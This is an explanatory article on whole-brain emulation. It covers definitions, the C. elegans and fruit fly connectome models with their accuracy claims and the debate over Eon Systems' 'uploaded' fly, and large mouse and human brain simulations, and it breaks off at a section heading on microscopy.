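# Whole-brain emulation: feasibility, partial understanding of the brain, and the modification of emulated minds

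## What whole-brain emulation is and how much understanding it needs

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and their connections, and run the model, which would behave much as the brain did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists want it because they could experiment freely on an emulated brain. Economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to work and society if someone could copy a skilled mind as easily as a file.

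In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared emulating a brain to moving old software to a new machine. A programmer who knows a program's language can translate it piece by piece for a different computer without knowing how the program as a whole works. Hanson supposed that scientists stay similarly ignorant of the brain's larger organisation but learn to identify its small units, such as cells and the junctions between them, and to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. Given one brain's units, their states and their connections, a computer could run them all and respond to the world in the same sort of way as the original. Hanson expected writing an intelligent program from scratch to be much harder.

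If the comparison holds and copying a brain requires only knowledge of its cells, people could build emulated minds before they know much about how to change them, and the minds might stay recognisably human for some time. If copying requires more knowledge than that, the builders will already know something about how to alter the minds they copy.

### Neurons, synapses and wiring

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that pass on electrical signals, according to estimates collected in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. All the other regions together have fewer than 1 billion.

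Each neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting roughly a millisecond that travels down its output fibre. The fibre meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where the pulse usually releases chemicals that make the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire. A mammalian neuron forms roughly 8,000 to 30,000 synapses. Estimates for the whole human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

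A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. On its own it does nothing, in the way that a circuit diagram does nothing. To run it, a modeller needs a neuron model, meaning equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs. A common simple one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as a point with a single voltage V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

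Here I is the current from the synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, V_rest is the voltage at rest, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. More detailed models simulate the ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out, or divide the branching cell into many compartments, each with its own voltage. All of these models have parameters that have to be set. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the number at 100 to 10,000 for a simple digital neuron and often millions for a detailed one.

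Brains also change as they run. Synapses strengthen or weaken according to recent activity, and connections form and disappear. Learning and memory depend on the rules that govern these changes, called update rules. An emulation with excellent neuron models and no update rules might manage a conversation, but it would probably keep no lasting memory of it.

### Emulation and simulation

The usual definitions come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a "roadmap" that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. The roadmap includes a formal version. Take a system with state x, input I and output O:

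x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own functions F and G, simulates the original if it starts in nearly the same state and, given the same inputs, produces outputs that stay within a set tolerance of the original's. It emulates the original only if F is the same function as f, apart from how the states are labelled, so producing the right outputs through a cleverly chosen G is not enough.

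Taken strictly, this standard would rule out emulating brains. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in slightly different states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that living brains are also noisy and still produce sensible thoughts. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy of a person would then need to say something the original might have said, rather than exactly what the original would have said.

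Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a memory, whereas an emulation would have the real memory or report that there was none. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans do not resolve single neurons, so the twin would also be a simulation in the roadmap's sense, however well it predicts.

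Behaviour alone is weak evidence of emulation. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had emulated a fly. Carboncopies Foundation replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, so almost any signal from the brain model would have made it look like a fly. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a better test, which is to poke the model or shine a light on it and see whether it keeps reacting as the real animal would, without accumulating errors.

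### How fine the copy has to be

The hardest technical question is which level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract information-processing modules at level 1 down to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6, and a few chose higher or lower levels.

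The choice of level also determines how much the builders must understand. A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builders must know what each brain region computes. A very fine one relies on well-understood physics but needs an impossible amount of computing power. Within limits, builders can use more computing power to make up for what they don't understand, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to be more detailed, and therefore more wasteful, than later ones.

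All of this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level, the details stop affecting the larger picture. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old machine can track bits and ignore the currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. They accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence. The 2025 survey still treats which details are necessary as an open empirical question. The candidates include hormones, direct electrical contacts between neurons and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

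### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues identify three capabilities that whole-brain emulation requires. The first is recording activity in living brains, with electrodes or with microscopes that image neurons engineered to glow when active. The second is mapping structure, which at present means chemically fixing a dead brain, cutting it into sections tens of nanometres thick, imaging the sections and tracing every neuron through them. The third is building a model that combines both kinds of data. The map shows which neurons connect, and the recordings help to set the model's parameters. Researchers then test the model against recordings they held back from the fitting.

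The three main capabilities in the 2008 roadmap were scanning, interpreting the scans and running the model. They did not include recording living brains. Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later complained to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the workshop's report dealt almost entirely with structure. The report left out system identification, which means working out what rules an unknown device follows.

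The porting comparison is weak on this point because a programmer has a manual for the language, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the brain's rules from the behaviour of cells. Electron microscope images contain little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Passive recordings are often consistent with more than one set of parameters, so Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure what follows. Even in ordinary computing, a port can fail because of details that look incidental. *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026) describes programs whose behaviour depends on an emulator's timing, memory use or handling of faults.

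How much of this a model must include depends on the kind of emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website sets out a "minimal brain emulation". *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), by the project's lead, gives a stricter list for a "biologically faithful" one.

| | Minimal (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Approximately all | All |
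| Wiring | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Verified wiring diagram |
| Cell types | A diversity of types | Diverse neurons and non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Detailed, with many compartments |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Growth and pruning of connections | Not listed | Complete |
| Neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that shift the activity of many neurons) | Not listed | Interacting systems with feedback |
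| Body | Not listed | Virtual body |

Because of the gaps in the middle column, a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and still be unable to learn, which would make it a poor worker. It could also be inaccurate, since the authors treat accuracy as a separate measurement.

They have also moved the threshold for "whole brain". The version of the report with a preface from September 2025 sets it at 90% of the neurons. The website puts it at 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, and the summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, from January 2026, uses these newer figures. The volume condition matters because the human cortex and cerebellum together hold nearly 99% of the neurons, so a model could meet either neuron threshold without including the brainstem, which keeps people breathing and awake.

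Sandberg and Bostrom also grade emulations by what they achieve. A "species generic" emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. This does not fit easily with the economic scenarios, which rely on copying the skills of particular people. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied, and the copy can start work at once because the original is already trained.

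Whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the original, is disputed. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain would produce no experience, just as a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that the force of this argument depends on whether consciousness needs the brain's wet chemistry or only an organisation that software can preserve. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly distinguishes duplicating a brain's material from realising its structure, and holds that only the structure matters. The economic arguments don't depend on settling these questions, because an employer would be paying for the emulation's behaviour. They need what Sandberg and Bostrom call a "social role-fit" emulation, one able to do all the tasks of some normal human job, which the two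 think involves no strong metaphysical assumption. Hanson observed that a copy that behaves like the original must at least act as if it feels.

### Three grades of understanding

People who argue about emulated minds often mean different things by "understanding the brain". Three grades are worth keeping apart.

Understanding the brain's cells means knowing how each type of neuron and synapse responds and changes. In principle, this is enough to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think scientists could know every component and interaction without learning how these produce intelligence. But they think emulation requires somewhat more in practice, because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and some understanding of higher-level activity to check that the model works.

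Emulating a computer chip requires knowing how its parts behave, but not how the whole chip processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and video games. The 2016 preprint describes a reconstruction that tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and it runs Donkey Kong. When the two applied neuroscientists' standard methods to the data, they found patterns but no useful account of how the chip processes information. The reconstruction still worked because engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does. Jonas stressed, in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that nothing in biology is that well understood.

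Understanding a subsystem means knowing what a part of the brain does, and what signals enter and leave it, well enough to alter it or replace it with another program. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events, is a likely candidate. Someone could replace it without understanding the rest of the brain, provided the replacement sent out the right signals. But the brain may not divide neatly into such parts. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* says that single neurons are reasonably well understood, but that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them as a chip does.

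Understanding the whole brain means knowing how its subsystems together produce thought, well enough to design a mind to specification. Anyone who understood it that well would have little need to copy brains, except to preserve particular people.

These grades may arrive out of order or close together. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that work toward emulation will first produce partial understandings of the brain, which AI developers could use well before anyone copies a person. A finished emulation would also be excellent for experiments, because an experimenter could stop it, change one thing, run it again and compare the results. Some changes would not require understanding a subsystem. With enough copies and a way to score their work, a firm could try small alterations without knowing what they would do and keep the ones that improved the scores.

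## The worm and the fruit fly: what a wiring diagram can reproduce

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the whole nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. This transparent roundworm is about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodites have 302 neurons each. Gerry Rubin arrived as a graduate student in 1971 at the British laboratory that made the diagram. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, he recalled that the laboratory had bought a giant computer for the job. The scientists took about two years to find out that it was far too weak, and they ended up tracing neurons with coloured markers on photographic prints.

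Forty years on, nobody has a program that behaves like a worm in every respect. The diagram shows how many synapses link two neurons but not how strongly those synapses act, and the neurons are awkward to model. Most do not fire spikes, as *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) notes, so a modeller has to give them smoothly varying activity. Some signals also bypass the wiring, because neurons release chemicals that act on cells well away from any synapse. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites imaging work in which the worm's anatomical connections alone poorly predicted how activity spread from cell to cell. It adds that a wiring diagram narrows down the ways a circuit might work but does not show which one the animal uses.

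A worm also needs a body, since it moves by pushing against its surroundings and feels the result. OpenWorm, an international open-science project, therefore models the body as well as the nervous system. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described a modular simulation engine that lets researchers change one part of the model, or add new data to it, without rebuilding the rest. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how two of the parts are joined: c302, a framework for building networks of worm neurons, and Sibernetic, which simulates the soft body in a fluid or gel. The goal was a platform for experiments, far short of a complete simulated worm, on which a biologist could delete chosen connections and watch what changed.

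In 2024 Zhao and colleagues released BAAIWorm, which simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings in one feedback loop. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, describes a design of this kind. The model reproduces the shapes of the neurons, their connections and the way signals pass between them. It converts neural activity into muscle contractions, which move the body through a simulated environment and so change the next sensory input. BAAIWorm's virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as living worms do. However, its synapses stay fixed in strength while it runs, so it does not learn. Living worms can learn, for example, to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill.

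### How FlyWire mapped a fly's brain

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and it walks, flies, courts and remembers smells. Yet in some respects it is easier to simulate. Many of its neurons do fire spikes, and biologists can use genetic tools to switch particular types on and off, so they can check a model's predictions one cell type at a time.

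The map that made this possible is called FlyWire. According to The New York Times (2024), the work began in 2013 with Davi Bock, then a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Cosmic Log's *Scientists map a fruit fly's brain and are thinking ahead* (2024) reports that slicing and imaging the brain of one adult female fly produced 21 million electron microscope images. Software then traced the neurons through the images.

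The software made many mistakes, such as merging two neurons into one or losing a thin branch halfway. Professional researchers and volunteers, some of them gamers, corrected these errors by hand in more than 3 million edits. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the proofreading for the first version at 33 person-years. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*, 149.2 metres of neural wiring, in a brain the size of a poppy seed.

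Electron microscope images do not show directly whether a synapse excites or inhibits. However, researchers had trained a program to guess which chemical a synapse releases from visual clues in the images. Using these guesses, Shiu and colleagues treated a whole neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit in flies, so the classification was an assumption for roughly a quarter of the neurons.

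### One equation for every neuron

The model that Shiu and colleagues built from this map is about as simple as a model of a whole brain can be. It has 127,400 neurons, all of those proofread in the version of the map they used, and each obeys the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows

τ_m dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V_rest) + g_i

where g_i is the input arriving through the neuron's synapses, expressed in millivolts. Without fresh spikes the input fades:

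τ_s dg_i/dt = −g_i

When another neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by an amount w_ij:

g_i → g_i + w_ij,  w_ij = W_syn · s_j · N_ij

N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, taken from the map. The sign s_j is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The values w_ij form the signed connection matrix, which has about 16 billion entries. Nearly all are zero because most pairs of neurons have no synapses between them.

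The remaining numbers are the same for every cell. Shiu and colleagues took most of them from earlier work on flies: a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45, a membrane time constant τ_m of 20 milliseconds and a synaptic time constant τ_s of 5. After a spike, the voltage returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. They fitted only W_syn, the effect of a single synapse, and chose 0.275 millivolts. At that value, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove one mouth neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

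It is easy to work out by hand what one cell does. Suppose an excitatory neuron has 100 synapses onto a resting cell and fires once. The input g jumps by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 millivolts and starts to fade. Solving the two equations gives the voltage above rest, t milliseconds after the jump:

V(t) − V_rest = (27.5/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The response peaks at 4.3 millivolts after about 9 milliseconds. The cell needs 7 millivolts to fire, so it stays silent. A single spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make it fire. But if the first neuron fires again 10 milliseconds later, the second response adds to what is left of the first, and the cell crosses the threshold and fires about 3 milliseconds after the second jump. An inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses, firing at the same moments, would cancel both responses exactly.

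The rest of the model repeats this sum across the brain. Every neuron is at rest by default, so none fires until the experimenter stimulates part of the model. Real neurons often fire spontaneously, and inhibition works partly by reducing that background firing. In the model, inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect on the neurons downstream.

### Sugar, water and dust

Shiu and colleagues first tested their model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the folding tube it eats through. FlyWire contains the whole path for this reflex, from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the mouth. When the team made the model's sugar neurons fire 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 times a second, 455 responded, including MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis.

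MN9's response to sugar is a weak test of the model, because the team had used it to choose W_syn. The neurons between the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9 are a better test, because W_syn is a single constant applied to the whole brain and can hardly pick out particular neurons. Earlier laboratory work had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the reflex. In the model, all ten types responded to sugar and eight could drive MN9.

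To test whether the wiring was responsible, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring. The shuffled networks used a constant chosen for the real network, so a few more of them might have worked with a different value. Even so, the result is hard to explain unless the pattern of connections carries most of the information.

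The team also silenced the 200 most active neurons in the model, one at a time, to see which ones the reflex needed. This method requires no theory of how the circuit works. It produced predictions that nobody had tested, including six types of neuron that a fly should need in order to extend its proboscis to water. When the team switched these off in living flies with a light-sensitive protein, the flies responded less for five of the six types. Of five other types predicted to be unnecessary for the response to water, four turned out to be unnecessary.

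The best of the feeding predictions concerns a class of taste neuron called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they inhibited MN9, but less powerfully than the neurons that detect bitter tastes. When the sugar signal was strong, only strong input from the bitter neurons silenced MN9. Shiu and colleagues tested this by activating each class of neuron with light while offering flies sugar. Activating either class suppressed the response to weak sugar, but only activating the bitter neurons stopped the flies from taking strong sugar. The model had correctly predicted a previously unknown function of the Ir94e neurons, including its limits. But the prediction depended on the guess that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made glutamate excitatory in the model, neither class inhibited MN9.

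Grooming provided a test of the model on a separate circuit. Flies brush their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there detect a disturbance. Starting from 147 of those neurons, the model identified members of all four known groups of cells that relay the signal. Two populations of the touch neurons connect directly to aBN1, a cell that drives grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first population strongly excited aBN1, although the synapse counts suggest that both should. Imaging in living flies showed the same result. Three apparently inhibitory neurons seem to cancel the second population's signal, since silencing them in the model restored the response, but nobody has yet tried this in a fly.

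The model's failures also help show what it is missing. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which frees the cells that neuron was suppressing. This cannot happen in the model, where every neuron starts silent. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in flies but had little effect in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model does not include. They blocked a gene in Usnea alone that neurons need to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

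### What the accuracy figures count

Eon Systems, the company that later gave this model a body, has promoted it by saying that it "predicted motor behavior" with 95% accuracy (Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of the co-founder's announcement). The number matches one experiment in the 2024 paper. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that only 11 types would lift it. Ten of those did, and so did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

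Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, though, so always predicting "no" would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues report that experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions they could check, and with 84% of those outside the activation screen.

These are mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cell responds or whether the fly needs it. The paper warns against trusting the model's absolute firing rates and says its precise timing may be poor. Within those limits, the results are fairly robust. Lowering W_syn by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. The scores measure how well wiring and signs predict which neurons influence which others in one-second simulations of two short reflexes. They don't show whether the model would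 behave sensibly over an hour.

The mapped fly was long dead, so every experiment tested the predictions on other flies. The predictions carried over because fly brains are very similar. Mineault writes that the species' wiring is highly stereotyped and drives much of its behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger role in the mammalian cortex. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the feeding and grooming results are evidence for emulating a generic fly, but we can learn little from them about copying an individual.

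### Eon's fly and its borrowed legs

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now leads engineering, released a video of the model controlling a simulated body. The virtual fly follows a taste trail towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced that this fly had been uploaded.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful than the announcement. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for one step. Eon's software then reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and turns it into commands for the body, whose movement changes what the fly senses next. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation with 87 joints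 that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

| Behaviour | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron type called oDN1, which sets forward speed | A controller trained to imitate real flies coordinates the six legs |
| Turning | Activity in two steering types, DNa01 and DNa02 | Eon chose by hand how much activity produces how much turn |
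| Grooming | A signal from antennal touch neurons to the neurons that command grooming | The body's controller moves the forelegs |
| Feeding | A signal from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | The body model carries out the movement |
| Vision | Very little influence on behaviour so far | A separate model of the visual system supplies the activity |

Eon compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, whose positions let someone predict roughly where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but Eon reads only a handful of these neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand that carry signals from its brain to its body and work in groups. Eon also describes the visual activity, which looks striking in the video, as somewhat "decorative".

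The connectome therefore determines only what the fly does and when. For grooming and feeding, the 2024 paper had already tested this against real flies. The closed loop was new, but the evidence from it is weak because the body's routines are built in. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

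Brunton and colleagues illustrated the problem by connecting the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the legs and body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor activity into forces at the fly's leg joints. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring cannot have contained instructions for using them. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain just as well.

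The experiment does not reproduce Eon's method. Eon's post says that the links between its brain and body were set by hand, and that the walking controllers had learned by imitation. But in both cases, a capable component sits between the neurons and the legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. The obvious test is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the virtual fly still finds its banana. Shiu and colleagues ran that control in 2024 for the brain without a body, but Eon's post reports no such control for the fly with a body.

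### The nerve cord and the video games

Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Preserving Hope puts the cord at about 15,000 neurons. In a real fly, these neurons turn a command such as "walk" into coordinated steps. On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Google and their collaborators published a map of a male fly that includes the cord.

The map covers 166,691 neurons, according to the preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Imaging the tissue at a resolution of 8 nanometres took seven electron microscopes 13 months, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The team compared the neurons with earlier maps and found that 96.4% of those in the brain had a counterpart in at least one female, which is evidence that individual flies are much alike.

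Even a map of this quality is incomplete. The software detected 312 million receiving sites, but roughly one in five detections was wrong, and it missed roughly one in five real sites. The team could attach both ends to a proofread neuron for only 40.1% of the connections. That leaves about 125 million connections, the number Januszewski and Jain (2026) give in *A connectomics milestone*, Google's account of the project. Most of the missing attachments are on the receiving side, where many of the tiniest branches remain unattached fragments.

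A separate team had already mapped a female's brain and nerve cord, in work first posted as a preprint in 2025. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* reports that local loops handle much of the control of movement, and that weaker long-range connections from the brain link them. If that is right, the nerve cord, which Eon's shortcut replaced, would produce a good part of the fly's characteristic movement as well as relaying signals from the brain.

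Within a week of the male map's release, programmers had connected it to the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber, Leong (2026) reported in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes a fly that parallel parks a car, after hundreds of failed attempts, and another with $100 of real bitcoin to trade. Programmers used AI coding tools for much of the programming.

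Some of this was careful work. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobbyist's machine that runs all 166,700 neurons with the constants from Shiu and colleagues. A webcam supplies the fly's vision, and its leg motor neurons drive a small walking robot whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. On a consumer graphics card, the whole nervous system runs about 1.5 times faster than real time. In 2024, simulating one second of the smaller, brain-only model took about five minutes on a single processor thread. Software adds up the activity of the leg neurons on each side and converts each total into a motor speed. Mechanical linkages then produce the steps, so the simulated nervous system does not have to coordinate them.

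### Why Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly

Mineault enjoyed the demonstrations but wrote in September 2026 that none of them amounted to an uploaded fly. One of his reasons was that a connectome leaves out the current each synapse passes, its delay and the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu and colleagues filled that gap by assuming, without measurements, that every neuron has identical properties, and this worked for some reflexes.

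Mineault also looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player's creator said that it had overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights until it performed the task. Mineault objects that the connectome is then "beside the point", for much the same reason as in the case of the worm in the fly's body. He thinks that mapping the nerve cord has made a proper loop through intact wiring a realistic but still hard research problem.

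People following the Beat Saber project wondered whether so much retraining would wipe out the fly's basic instincts, such as looking for food, according to *Энтузиасты научили цифровую модель мозга мухи играть в Beat Saber* on the Russian gaming site Playground.ru. The same question will matter for larger brains. The project's developer plans to put the altered brain back in a simulated natural environment to find out. Within days, people with no theory of the fly's brain had started altering it for a task and worrying about side effects.

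Eon had answered similar criticism months before Mineault wrote. Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the original word, telling The Verge, in remarks quoted by Preserving Hope, that uploading is not all or nothing and comes in different levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would be any model that uses anatomical wiring. Some neuroscientists had already been using the word loosely. Sebastian Seung, one of FlyWire's leaders, told The New York Times in 2024 that mind uploading "for a fly, at least" was becoming mainstream science.

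Eon and its critics disagree less on the substance than the headlines suggest. Eon writes in its own post that the work does not prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. None of this criticism undermines the narrower result from 2024, that wiring and signs, with one fitted constant, were enough to reproduce parts of two reflexes and to predict some things about them that biologists did not know.

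Learning has been harder to reproduce. The most direct attempt so far is the fly that plays Doom, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains that when the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons in the model. This changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the structure where flies form associations. But Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the fly learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed its conditioning tests. The rules for how real synapses change are hard to measure, so a failure like this could come from the wrong rule, the wrong wiring or a game that a fly's brain can't make sense of.

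The fly results concern behaviour that nearly all flies share, so they don't show whether a model can reproduce an individual's memories. Anyone copying a skilled worker would want the copy to keep what that worker had learned. Flies can learn to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock. A researcher could train one fly this way, map its brain and test whether a model of it avoids the same odour while a model of an untrained fly does not. Nobody has yet reported doing this.

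## The mouse and the human brain: scanning, computing and cost

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. The best map so far covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium, which published the map in 2025, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over 14 sessions of 80 minutes. The researchers then killed the mouse, cut the same tissue into thin sections and imaged them, producing more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, software found 523 million synapses in a volume holding roughly 120,000 neurons. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the axons, the neurons' output fibres.

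The cube is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain, but its wiring and activity were recorded in the same animal, so modellers can check which patterns of connection go with which patterns of firing. No comparable dataset exists for humans. In 2024 a team published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy. The map contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully corrected 104 by the time it was published. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, put samples of this size at one-millionth of a human brain. Even this small sample contained unexpected structures, including axons that form knots.

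### Large simulations with inferred wiring

Modellers who wanted something bigger have had to infer the wiring. The Blue Brain Project placed detailed virtual neurons in a piece of rat cortex at measured densities, connected them wherever their branches came close together, and then pruned the connections until the number of synapses looked realistic. Its most important recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, with roughly 52,000 detailed ones surrounded by simple point neurons.

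The Allen model's builders adjusted its connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. In a later study, researchers found that the model still did not match recordings of currents flowing through the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different settings can produce similar activity, so even a good match does not show that the wiring is right.

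Human-scale models are cruder. A Japanese team simulated a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on the K supercomputer, 578 times slower than real time. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. Their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons says the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time.

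The Fudan model took its wiring from MRI scans of an author's brain, in blocks three millimetres across. Each block holds about two million neurons on average, and the scans do not show which of them connect. The model also has about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. After fitting, its activity correlated with real brain scans at 0.75 across the cortex, a respectable result for a simulation. But the model could not contain the author's memories, because nobody had measured the synapses that store them.

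### Electron and expansion microscopy

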